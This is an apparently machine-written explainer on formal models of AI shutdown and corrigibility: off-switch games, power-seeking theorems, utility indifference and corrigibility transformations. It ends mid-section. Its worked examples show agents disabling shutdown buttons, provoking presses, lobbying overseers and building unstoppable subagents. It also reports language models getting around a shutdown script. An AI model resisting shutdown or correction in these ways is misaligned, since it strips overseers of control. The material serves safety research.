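# Formal models that place human overseers inside an AI agent's environment

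## What it means to put an overseer inside an agent's environment

An agent is a system that takes actions in pursuit of an objective, and its environment is everything outside it that responds to those actions. Most mathematical models of agents leave out the people in charge of them. Over the past decade or so, AI safety researchers have built a smaller family of models that include an overseer, meaning the human or humans who can observe, interrupt, correct or shut down the agent. Researchers can use these models to calculate whether the agent would better achieve its objective if the overseer had less influence over it. The answer varies between models and depends a good deal on how the modeller describes the overseer.

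The worry is much older than the models. On 15 May 1951 the BBC Third Programme broadcast *Can digital computers think?*, a talk by the mathematician Alan Turing. Near the end, Turing imagined machines that think more intelligently than people do. He said that even if people could keep them subservient, for instance "by turning off the power at strategic moments", humans as a species would feel greatly humbled. He did not discuss in that passage whether a machine might interfere with the switch.

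The computer scientist Steve Omohundro raised that possibility in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in a conference volume in February 2008. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves unless designers explicitly counteract the tendency. The transcript of the accompanying talk, Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), uses the example of a chess-playing robot. If somebody turns the robot off, it plays no more chess, so any action that lets this happen ranks very low by the robot's own values. The computer scientist Stuart Russell later applied the argument to a robot that fetches coffee. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell wrote that death is not bad in itself for such a robot, but "it is hard to fetch the coffee if you are dead". He concluded that Turing's reliance on the off-switch was misplaced. This somewhat overstates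 Turing's reliance on it, since his sentence begins "Even if".

These verbal arguments don't establish how strong the pressure is, or whether some objectives or kinds of overseer would remove it. Answering those questions requires a quantitative model.

### Agents, rewards and optimal value

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, transition probabilities and a reward function. At each step the agent observes the current state and takes an action, then receives a numerical reward as the world moves to a new state. The probabilities for the new state depend only on the current state and the action. Because of this restriction, called the Markov property, the state must include every past event that still matters, such as somebody cutting the wire to a stop button.

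A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state. Modellers compare policies by their expected total reward, usually discounted. A reward k steps from now is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away counts for about 0.35, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted total reward starting from that state.

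The optimal value of a state is the highest value that any policy can obtain from it. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) write it as V\*(s, γ) = max over π of V^π(s, γ), where s is the state and π ranges over the policies. A policy that attains this maximum is optimal, and at least one always exists. The reward function defines the task and is fixed from outside, so the agent cannot rewrite it at will. Nothing in these definitions refers to survival, fear or a wish to stay switched on, so if an optimal policy protects the agent from shutdown, it does so because of the rewards and the transition probabilities.

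### Where the overseer can go

By the usual convention, an agent's environment includes anything the agent cannot change at will. This covers the overseer and her button, and often the agent's own motors. But a model of the environment can leave the overseer out. For example, a machine that sorts parcels and earns a reward of 1 per step can be modeled as an MDP with a single state, "sorting". The machine's value in this MDP is the same whether or not somebody stands beside it with a hand on the off switch. No action in the MDP affects the switch and no state records whether it works, so the MDP cannot be used to work out whether disabling the switch would increase the machine's reward.

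Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University site, turns this observation into an objection to Omohundro. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers defined, so it makes no sense to suggest that more computing power would lead the program outside that space. This seems right for a program that searches over chess positions, since no line of play includes guarding the power cable, and it does count against the phrase "of any design". But Omohundro's robot acts in the physical world, and a machine that plans its way around a warehouse needs a description of the warehouse, which may include switches and staff. The remaining question is which policy is optimal when the overseer does appear in the model from which the agent chooses its actions.

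How the overseer is modelled also matters. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that one learning problem can have several formulations, and that optimal value depends on where the modeller draws the line between agent and environment. Jiang studies learning with approximate value estimates, not oversight, but the same point applies to a theorem about an overseer, which holds for one way of modelling her.

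The simplest way to model an overseer is to build her into the rules for how the environment changes. The modeller adds an "off" state that the agent can never leave and a probability of entering it, and the model represents the overseer only through that probability. Alternatively, the overseer can replace the agent's chosen action with her own on some steps. In a causal diagram, where arrows run from causes to effects, a variable such as "the human presses the button" represents the overseer. The modeller can then check whether a path of arrows runs from the agent's decision through that variable to the agent's reward.

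In game-theoretic models, the overseer is a second player with her own options and payoff. She also knows things the agent doesn't, so the agent learns something when she presses the off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known model of this kind. Designers can also represent the overseer in the agent's objective, by rewarding the agent for preserving some measure of what people are still able to do.

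### The incentive to defer

One quantity makes these models comparable. The incentive to defer, written Δ, is the value of leaving the overseer's influence in place minus the value of the agent's best alternative:

Δ = V(leave her influence in place) − V(best alternative)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced Δ for their own game as the value to the robot of letting the human decide minus the value of its next best option, and the definition extends fairly easily to the other models. Both values come from the agent's own reward function, so the overseer's interests count only if the modeller has written them into it. When the best alternative is to bypass the overseer, a negative Δ means that the agent gets more reward by removing her influence.

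Return to the parcel machine and give it an overseer. The machine earns 1 per step and γ is 0.9. After each step she shuts it down for good with probability p, and from then on it earns nothing. If the machine leaves the button alone, its value V satisfies

V = 1 + 0.9 × (1 − p) × V

because it collects 1 now and, with probability 1 − p, finds itself one step later in the same position. Solving for V gives 1/(1 − 0.9(1 − p)). At p = 0.1 this is 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26. The risk of shutdown has the same effect on the sum as a heavier discount: the machine's future is worth what it would be worth to a machine that faced no overseer and had γ = 0.81.

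Now add a second action, which disables the button and takes one step. During that step the machine earns nothing and she cannot shut it down. Afterwards it earns 1 per step forever, which is worth 10, or 0.9 × 10 = 9 after discounting for the one-step delay. So Δ = 5.26 − 9 ≈ −3.74, and the optimal policy disables the button immediately, since sorting for one more step first would reduce the total to 1 + 0.81 × 9 = 8.29.

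| Chance of shutdown after each step | Value with the button left alone | Value of disabling it | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 9 | +1.00 |
| 1% | 9.17 | 9 | +0.17 |
| 1.23% (1 in 81) | 9.00 | 9 | 0 |
| 5% | 6.90 | 9 | −2.10 |
| 10% | 5.26 | 9 | −3.74 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 9 | −7.18 |

Disabling the button is worthwhile for the machine once p exceeds 1/81, about 1.2%. For any discount rate γ, the break-even point is p = ((1 − γ)/γ)². At γ = 0.99 it drops to about one in ten thousand, and at γ = 0.5 or below, disabling is never worth the lost step, however high the risk of shutdown. A far-sighted machine therefore has reason to disable a button even if its overseer hardly ever presses it. The table also implies, awkwardly for the overseer, that the more she uses the button, the more the machine gains by disabling it.

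The positive entries come entirely from the payoff the machine loses by disabling the button. If it lost nothing, the alternative would be worth 10, and Δ would be negative for every p above zero.

The machine's incentive depends on the reward as well as the risk. Suppose each step of sorting gives the machine a reward of −1 instead of 1. Leaving the button alone is then worth −5.26 and disabling it −9, so the machine does better with a working button. If it can also switch itself off, which is worth 0, that becomes the best alternative. Δ is then −5.26, and this time the negative sign means that the machine does better by shutting itself down. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) makes the general point that if shutdown is worth 0, an agent can gain by either preventing shutdown or causing it, unless its expected future reward is exactly zero.

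The same calculation applies to correction. Hudson (2025) notes that most goals are better achieved by an AI that keeps pursuing them, so a partly trained system often has an incentive to avoid further changes to its goal. Suppose the overseer retrains the parcel machine to water plants instead of switching it off. A future in which the machine waters plants and sorts nothing has zero value under its present reward function, so with the same p, Δ is again −3.74.

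### Optimal, learned and harmful

For the parcel machine, disabling the button is optimal. The calculation does not show that a real system trained on this reward would come to disable the button, or that this would be bad for people, although people often infer both.

A trained system has whatever policy its training produced, which may not be the optimal one. A planner that already has the transition probabilities can calculate the 9 without ever touching the button. A system that learns by trial and error has to try the action first. That step gives a reward of 0 instead of the 1 it would have received for sorting, and the benefit appears only over the many steps that follow. The guarantees that simple learning algorithms reach the optimal policy assume unlimited exploration, which no real training run provides. Turner and colleagues prove that in many environments most reward functions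 make it optimal to keep options open. They treat optimal policies as a reasonable stand-in for highly intelligent agents, and leave the extension to learned, real-world policies for future work.

Leike and colleagues trained agents in a suite of small grid environments. In the off-switch environment, an agent crosses a warehouse to reach a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. Its path runs through a corridor cell that, half the time, holds it in place until the episode ends at 100 steps. The agent can disable the interruption by pressing a button elsewhere on the grid, but this makes its path longer. An interrupted episode scores about −100, so the highest-reward policy takes the detour of a few steps to press the button. The designers also scored each agent on a second function that it never observed. This function counts only episodes without an interruption, so the detour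 only lowers the score.

Leike and colleagues ran two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, across the suite. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but both did poorly on the hidden scores in the four problems where the two measures differ, including the off-switch problem. The researchers expected this, since neither algorithm has any mechanism for pursuing a score it cannot observe. The results are decent evidence that learners find policies that disable oversight when the grid is at most ten cells by ten and the button is within easy reach. They are much weaker evidence about settings where disabling oversight takes a long plan that the learner would rarely find by chance.

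The gap between optimal and learned behaviour also affects what "corrigible" means. The word usually describes an agent that lets humans correct, modify or shut it down and does not act to prevent this. *New paper* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, applied it to a system that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention" in spite of default incentives to resist. This definition concerns conduct, so a system could meet it even with a negative Δ if its training happened to produce a policy that leaves the button alone. Hudson's definition concerns the goal, which is corrigible if it gives no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper updates. That comes close to requiring that Δ never be negative where bypassing the overseer is the alternative. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes corrigibility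 as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing her. An agent that talked its overseer out of pressing the button would fail that test even if the button worked.

The parcel example doesn't show whether the machine's behavior is harmful. The reward of 1 per step could represent parcels that people need or parcels that should never leave the building. The shutdowns could come from a watchful supervisor or from a faulty fuse, in which case everyone is better off if the machine fixes it. Δ is −3.74 in all these cases. A positive Δ doesn't show that the machine is harmless either, because at p = 1% it would leave the button alone even if the sorting were doing damage.

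The example does not distinguish the supervisor from the fuse because it represents her only as a probability. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyze a game in which the robot can bypass the human without penalty. If she decides with fixed odds, regardless of how good the robot's action is, the expected value of letting her decide is a weighted average of the values of acting and switching off. That average never exceeds the better of the two, so the robot cannot gain by deferring to her. It can gain only if her decision depends on something the robot does not know.

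## Shutdown as one more state the agent can reach

The parcel machine model represented the overseer only as a probability of entering the off state. A still simpler model drops that probability and treats being off as one more state the agent can choose to enter. Whether the parcel machine gained by avoiding the off state depended on its reward function. Turner and colleagues instead hold the states, actions and transition probabilities constant and vary the reward function to ask how many reward functions favor staying on. They wanted to make precise the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that a few subgoals, such as survival and resources, help with almost any final goal.

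### A count with four end states

Suppose a machine starts in a lobby, where it can either shut down or walk into a hallway. From the hallway it enters room A, B or C and stays there for good, so its possible end states are off and the three rooms. Every state gets a reward drawn independently from the same distribution, say uniform between 0 and 1. This includes the off state, which always earned nothing in the parcel example.

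When γ is close to 1, the single reward for crossing the hallway is negligible compared with the reward the machine collects at every later step, so the optimal policy leads to whichever end state has the highest reward. Each of the four is equally likely to have it, so shutdown is optimal for a quarter of the reward functions. This fraction doesn't depend on the distribution being uniform. Any four different rewards, say 10, 5, 3 and 0, can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways, and the off state receives the 10 in six of them.

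The incentive to defer, Δ, is here the value of shutting down minus the value of walking on. Multiplying it by (1 − γ)/γ, which doesn't change its sign, gives

R(off) − (1 − γ) × R(hallway) − γ × (the highest of the three room rewards).

A single uniform draw averages 1/2 and the highest of three draws averages 3/4, so with γ near 1 the scaled Δ averages about −1/4. A uniform draw exceeds a number x between 0 and 1 with probability 1 − x, so Δ is positive for a share 1 − [(1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4] = 1/2 − γ/4 of reward functions. This share falls as the discount rate γ rises.

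| Discount rate γ | Share of reward functions for which shutdown is optimal |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 37.5% |
| 0.9 | 27.5% |
| 0.99 | 25.25% |
| close to 1 | 25% |

A very short-sighted machine compares the off state only with the hallway, and each is equally likely to have the higher reward, while a far-sighted machine compares the off state with everything beyond the hallway. With 99 rooms instead of three, the share of reward functions for which shutdown is optimal near γ = 1 would drop to 1%.

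### POWER, and what "tend to" means

Turner and colleagues start from a philosophical view of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. A state's optimal value covers only one reward function, so they average it over many to measure how well placed the agent is in general. Their measure, POWER, is this average with two adjustments:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The expectation E runs over a distribution of reward functions R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent cannot affect. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. In the example, the off state has a POWER of 1/2 and the hallway 3/4, whatever the discount rate. An action counts as seeking more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER.

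A state's POWER depends on the distribution over reward functions, though. If all the probability sits on a reward function that gives reward only in the off state, the off state has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore consider every version of a distribution that results from permuting which state gets which reward, and call this set the distribution's orbit. One quantity is greater than another "for most" distributions if, in every orbit, the first is larger than the second in at least as many versions as it is smaller. Optimal policies "tend to" take an action when, for most distributions in this sense, it has a greater probability of being optimal than the alternative.

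So "most" guarantees only a tie or better, with every permutation counted equally. When the rewards are drawn independently from a single distribution, permuting them doesn't change their joint distribution, so the inequality holds for that distribution itself. The definition also covers a reward function that the designer knows exactly, and the claim is then about that function and its permutations.

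The definition of POWER does not guarantee that optimal policies seek it. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the lower-POWER action is optimal for two thirds of uniformly drawn reward functions. Because seeking POWER is not always optimal, the link between POWER and optimal choice has to be proved under specific conditions.

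### The theorem and its conditions

Turner and colleagues prove their results for MDPs with finitely many states and actions, in which the agent fully observes the state and the reward depends only on the state. One result holds for every discount rate, and a broader one holds for γ = 1.

The result that holds at every discount rate compares two actions by the visit patterns they allow. A visit pattern is the discounted tally of how often each state comes up under a given policy. If the patterns available after action a contain a copy of those available after action b, up to swapping pairs of states, and the agent can reach the states concerned only through a or b, then a tends to be optimal over b. The lobby example fails this condition because shutting down puts the machine in one unchanging state from the next step onward, and no policy through the hallway does the same. If the machine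 could also stand in the hallway forever, the condition would hold. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that such symmetries are hard to satisfy.

The main theorem of "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" assumes that the agent maximizes average reward per step, which corresponds to γ = 1. Only the agent's long-run pattern then matters, meaning how often it occupies each state in the limit. Suppose one set of long-run patterns contains a copy of another, and neither set shares any states with the remaining patterns that could be uniquely best. Then, for any distribution over reward functions, optimal policies tend to end up in the larger set. A corollary is that if the agent can remain in a particular state forever, optimal policies tend to end up somewhere else, provided there is somewhere else to stay. If there are two or more alternatives, the reverse tendency does not hold.

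The corollary concerns where the agent ends up, not the states it passes through. A robot might idle in the middle of a room for a while and still satisfy it. Turner and colleagues apply it to shutdown by noting that the off state has no exit, so a policy that ends elsewhere must never enter it. This requires shutdown to be permanent. If somebody switches the machine back on every morning, the off state is only a state it passes through, and shutting down every night is consistent with the corollary.

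The 2021 theorem also leaves open how many more settings favor staying on than favor shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that if n different swaps each turn a shutdown-favoring setting into a distinct setting that favors staying on, then at least n times as many settings favor staying on. In the four-state example, the off state can swap rewards with each of three rooms, so n is 3. This matches the count of 18 orders that favor staying on and six that favor shutdown.

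They also dropped the assumption that the agent is optimal, requiring only that its decision procedure be retargetable, meaning that changing its parameters can redirect it from one outcome to the others. A machine that picked among the four end states at random would also shut down a quarter of the time. Their counterexample is a "stubborn" procedure that picks the same outcome whatever its parameters. A system that shut down on request whatever task its designers gave it would be stubborn in this sense, so the theorem would not apply to it.

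### What the count leaves out

The machine in the lobby enters the off state only by its own action. The transition probabilities don't depend on what it did earlier, so if it chooses a room instead, no overseer notices and goes after it. Turner and colleagues go beyond the mathematics when they write that average-optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them, if physically possible. This is plausible when resistance works and takes little effort. But if the overseer cuts the power as soon as she notices interference, interfering could make shutdown more likely than leaving the button alone, and the count might then favor leaving it alone.

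"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" conjectures that, when the discount factor γ is near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. It leaves open the formal question of when POWER-seeking disempowers others, because its model contains only one agent. Later work addressed the question by studying POWER in games with a human player.

The model also doesn't explain why an overseer would press a button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), a philosopher's critique of the formal arguments, emphasizes this omission. A person's request to shut down is a credible signal that carrying on may end badly, and an agent that took this into account might prefer to be off. But the agent in the lobby already has the reward function and the transition probabilities, so a request could give it no new information.

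### Useful for many goals, or likely to be pursued?

In another paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) disputes the inference from the count to behavior. He distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals from the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue it. Discussions of instrumental convergence often conflate the two. Money, for example, would help with many of his goals, but he does not rob a bank to get it because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

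This objection is weaker than it looks as a criticism of the theorem. A reward function in an MDP is supposed to represent everything the agent values, including its scruples. If avoiding shutdown is better overall by that measure, an optimal agent will avoid it, so what is most useful to the agent is also what it pursues. If obeying the overseer matters enough to it, the off state has a high reward and the agent belongs to the quarter that shuts down. The objection has more force against using the count to predict which reward function an agent will have, and Thorstad makes two further arguments on this point.

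Thorstad points out that an agent acts on its own values, not on permutations of them. The permutations are relevant only if an agent whose values favor shutdown could easily have ended up with the permuted values instead. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the two values describes someone who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad was lucky not to be that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options increases the number of permutations that favor crime without making crime more likely.

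The other argument replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can move among freely but never leave, each a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. If Dreamland in the lobby example has twelve states where the machine can stay forever, there are fifteen end states, and entering Dreamland is optimal for 12/15, or 80%, of reward functions when γ is near 1. Shutting down was optimal for only 25%, though the machine is just as useless in Dreamland as it is when off. Thorstad argues that either the danger has an easy fix, or a sophisticated agent would value all the Dreamland states about equally, in which case counting states was never a good guide to what it would do.

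The quarter is hard to defend as a probability, because the share changes with how finely the modeller divides the world into states. One reply is that most goals people would give a machine concern the world outside it, where a running machine can do more than one that is shut down. This seems right, but it relies on what the goals are, which the count was meant to avoid.

Turner and colleagues accept part of the criticism. They agree that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so nobody should expect an arbitrary one, but reply that reward functions that avoid bad incentives may still be hard to find. It also helps their case that designers build machines to do things, and a reward function that gives the most reward for being off is useless for almost any job. The reward functions that people choose may therefore favor shutdown less often than one would expect from the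 count, unless designers deliberately include deference.

Thorstad also objects that avoiding shutdown differs from seeking to disempower humanity, and that the theorem bears mainly on avoiding shutdown. This is a problem for arguments about existential catastrophe, but less so for the narrower claim that an agent often benefits from removing its off switch.

### How far power predicts choices

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to keep what is right in the thesis without relying on MDPs. Tarsney's agent maximizes expected utility in a finite decision tree, where choices and chance events lead to final outcomes. Its utility function is drawn at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no possible utility function, and almost never gives every outcome the same utility. The agent has more power at one point in the tree than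 at another if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes.

If one branch offers every lottery available on another and some more, a random agent is strictly more likely to choose the branch with more. If the extra lotteries surround the smaller set on every side, the agent chooses the larger branch with probability 1. A dead agent has a single lottery, which is whatever happens without it. With some idealization, a living agent could get that lottery too by doing nothing, so survival offers every lottery that death does and more.

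Real choices nearly always involve a trade-off, and one set of lotteries rarely contains the other. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose, because the choice can depend on how easily the agent is satisfied. Suppose there are four outcomes. One branch lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. The other branch lets it raise any one to a probability of 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the other three gets an expected utility of 1 from the first branch and 5/6 from the second. An agent that cares for only one outcome gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Neither branch gives both agents more power, so the prediction depends on which kind of agent one expects.

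The same limit applies to overseers. If tampering with a button takes time or risks damage, the branch with a disabled button no longer contains every option in the other branch, and knowing that survival is generally useful isn't enough to predict what the agent will do. Tarsney thinks the thesis is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, or near-absolute power. No expected-utility maximizer can do better than absolute power, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. In a world of many rivals, where even the strongest has no real hope of gaining such power and trying is dangerous, the thesis may imply little about behavior.

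Tarsney does not find the limited result reassuring, since he thinks a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. But he does not claim that the goals of real systems are anything like random. Power in his sense also isn't inherently competitive. For example, if each person in a group of friends would give way to any of the others on pizza toppings, each has absolute power over the pizza.

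### From optimal policies to trained systems

Turner's view of the result changed. His dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), uses it to answer people who propose simply turning off a misbehaving AI. It argues that plans for avoiding shutdown score higher under the vast majority of objectives, and that a system smarter than its overseers would prepare for the attempt. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post on the theorem, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. Reward changes a network's parameters during training, but the trained network is not guaranteed to pursue reward, especially in situations it did not encounter in training.

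Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to extend the argument to trained agents in 2023. In the account of their theorem in Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, training determines the agent's choices only in the states it visits, and every reward function that fits those choices is equally likely to be the one it learned. Suppose the agent then reaches an unfamiliar state where it can shut down. For any learned reward function that favors shutdown, swapping the reward of the off state with that of a state the agent can keep returning to gives another function that the agent is equally likely to have learned. If γ is high enough, shutdown is suboptimal under this second function. Each additional state the agent can keep returning to gives another such function, so shutdown becomes less likely as the number of these states grows.

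Thorstad objects to the equal weighting. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake merely because no albino snake appeared in its training. Systems trained on broad data generalize, though imperfectly, so one that has learned to honor shutdown requests may also honor new ones. The objection seems sound against the equal weighting, but it doesn't show which way a given system will generalize. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which is more sympathetic to the power-seeking results, also treats it as an open empirical question whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

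Some behavioral evidence comes from an experiment, reviewed by Thorstad, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the script and carried on in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting when the prompt explained how to comply, or when it told them that they were being shut down so a more capable system could replace them. A policy that protected its future options should have resisted replacement as much as any other shutdown, so the behavior looks more like persistence with an assigned task despite unclear instructions. These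 were single tasks with little at stake, and more capable models have since come out.

The result of the count still holds for optimal policies. Turner's dissertation recalls an example from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, in which a system turns the whole Earth into computing hardware to improve its chance of proving a mathematical conjecture. Turner stresses that the system has no ill will and is only searching for the plan that scores best. The machine in the lobby is a much smaller case of the same thing. It avoids the off state for three quarters of reward functions because walking on gives it three chances at a high reward and shutting down gives it one. The model contains no people, so the machine can't be avoiding shutdown out of hostility toward them.

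## Reward functions that make a shutdown button neutral

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) models an agent whose programmers decide whether it should shut down. The agent acts once, observes whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then acts again. It can use its first action to do its job, to prevent the button from being pressed, or to cause the programmers to press it. The programmers have two utility functions, each of which assigns a number to a complete course of events. U_N rewards normal work, and U_S rewards shutting down properly. The programmers need the button because U_N is only a first attempt at describing what they want.

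The agent's utility function must combine U_N, for normal operation, with U_S, for shutdown, and satisfy five requirements. The agent should shut down after a press, gain nothing by preventing one, and gain nothing by causing one. It should build only subagents and successors that also obey shutdown commands, and it should otherwise maximize U_N. The third requirement matters because an agent that would gain from a press but can't reach the button might do harm on purpose to make the programmers press it.

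### Putting a price on shutdown

The simplest combination uses U_N, which rewards normal work, if nobody presses the button and U_S, which rewards shutting down, if somebody does. The agent's incentive to prevent or cause a press then depends on how much a proper shutdown is worth. Suppose normal work is worth 10 and the programmers press the button half the time. Suppose also that guarding the button lowers the chance of a press to 10%, provoking the programmers raises it to 90%, and either action reduces the value of normal work to 9.

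| First action | Chance of a press | Expected utility, shutdown worth 0 | Shutdown worth 10 | Shutdown worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 5.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| Guard it | 10% | 8.1 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Provoke a press | 90% | 0.9 | 9.9 | 18.9 |

If shutdown is worth 0, the agent guards the button, and Δ is 5 − 8.1 = −3.1. If it is worth 20, the agent provokes a press, and Δ is −3.9. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that the agent will give up some reward to prevent a press if shutdown is worth too little, and to cause one if it is worth too much. In this example, the agent has no reason to interfere if shutdown is worth between 7.75 and 10.25, but this range exists only because interfering reduces its reward. Otherwise, shutdown would have to be worth exactly 10. Even the right value can stop working when circumstances change. If the agent wins the lottery,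 its normal work may become worth 100, and it would again have a reason to avoid a shutdown worth 10.

### The correction term

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) described a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A very intelligent AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the detonation, so that it would gain nothing by taking control.

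In the version that Soares and colleagues analyze, the agent receives U_S plus a correction after a press. The correction depends on its first action, a₁:

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

The second term cancels the utility the agent expects from shutting down, and the first replaces it with what the agent would have expected from normal work. If v is E[U_N | no press; a₁] and p is the chance of a press, the expected utility of a₁ is p × v + (1 − p) × v = v, which doesn't depend on p. The correction doesn't depend on the agent's second action, so it doesn't change which second action is best, and the agent still shuts down after a press.

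With shutdown worth 0, the correction in the example is 10 for leaving the button alone and 9 for either kind of interference. Leaving it alone is therefore worth 10 and interfering 9, so Δ is +1, the cost of interfering. If guarding the button were free, both would be worth 10 and Δ would be zero. Without the correction, guarding would give a Δ of 5 − 9 = −4.

The designers don't need to know these numbers beforehand, because the agent calculates f from its own predictions. But they must write both utility functions and get the agent to maximize the result. U_S alone is hard to specify. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people if it stopped controlling its machinery immediately, but an orderly shutdown might take days.

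### What an indifferent agent neglects

Soares and colleagues raise two objections to their own construction. The first concerns the requirement about subagents. Suppose the agent is writing control software for heavy machinery. Software that obeys the shutdown command takes slightly longer to write, so normal work is worth 9.99 instead of 10. With the quicker software, the machinery keeps running after the button is pressed, and U_S is −1,000 instead of 0. The correction is 9.99 for the obedient software and 1,010 for the other, so the agent values the two at 9.99 and 10 and writes the dangerous one. Because the correction cancels the U_S penalty, the agent would make the same choice however small the saving and however large the penalty.

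The other objection is that the agent has a reason to manage the news. Imagine that U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the coin expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10, and the agent builds the arm. More generally, the agent has reason to take wild gambles and arrange for the button to be pressed after every outcome except the best one.

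Soares and colleagues thought that replacing conditional probabilities with counterfactual reasoning might fix the coin problem. The machinery seemed harder to them to fix, since the compensation is central to how indifference works.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman 2020, first posted in 2019) addresses the machinery problem. Its running example is an agent in charge of a car factory. Each petrol car earns a reward of 2 until the public presses a "stop petrol cars" button, and −2 afterwards. Each electric car always earns 1. The agent makes ten cars per step, or nine if it uses some capacity to lobby for delaying the press. Without lobbying, the public presses the button after step six. Each step of delay adds 10 to the agent's total reward and each step of lobbying subtracts 2, so the agent lobbies.

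In simulations with moderate lobbying power, raising the reward for electric cars after the button press to exactly 2 stops the agent's lobbying. At 1.5 the agent lobbies for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one. Holtman has the agent calculate the balancing amount itself when the press comes, an idea he credits to Armstrong. He proves that the resulting agent meets all five requirements, including the one about subagents, in a large set of "non-hostile" universes. The proof covers any baseline reward function, but the designers must be able to transform that function explicitly. The simulated agent also predicts its toy universe perfectly. In a later paper, Holtman found a case where an agent meets every requirement but is still less corrigible than one would like, so the list may be incomplete.

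### Rejecting an update for free

In Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), the agent chooses with each action whether to accept or reject any update its overseers send, and rejecting loses it no reward. An agent with an ordinary goal would reject updates, but it would have no reason to sacrifice reward to avoid them in some other way. Hudson then changes the reward so that the agent accepts updates instead. The new reward for each action is the long-run value that the original goal assigns to taking that action and rejecting updates, whether or not the agent rejects them. Accepting updates earns a small bonus, δ. Hudson also sets the agent's discount factor to zero, so the agent cares only about this immediate reward and not about keeping its goal for later.

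Take an action worth 10 that the overseer will want to stop, an unplugging option that costs 1, and a bonus of 0.1.

| Choice | Value under the original goal | Value after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Act, reject updates | 10 | 10.0 |
| Act, accept updates | 0 | 10.1 |
| Unplug, reject updates | 9 | 9.0 |
| Unplug, accept updates | 9 | 9.1 |

Δ goes from 0 − 10 = −10 to 10.1 − 10 = +0.1. The agent picks the same basic action as before, so Hudson expects no loss of performance, but it now lets the overseer stop it. The coin trick also fails, because an agent that rejected the press on tails would still get nothing for tails, so the arm adds nothing to the 5 it expects anyway. This is roughly the kind of counterfactual calculation Soares and colleagues had hoped for.

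The designers can start from a flawed reward function, but they need good estimates of long-run value under it, and these estimates must describe what happens when the agent rejects updates. The goal also must not reward blocking updates for its own sake. If the agent can block updates without losing reward, it is indifferent between blocking them and leaving them alone, so Hudson advises designing the update channel so that disrupting it reduces the agent's reward. A modified version extends the guarantee to any agents that the original agent creates. Two gridworld experiments, covering shutdown and a major change of goal, produced the intended behavior. This is encouraging, but long-run values are easy to learn in grids this small.

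### Why a fixed reward on outcomes falls short

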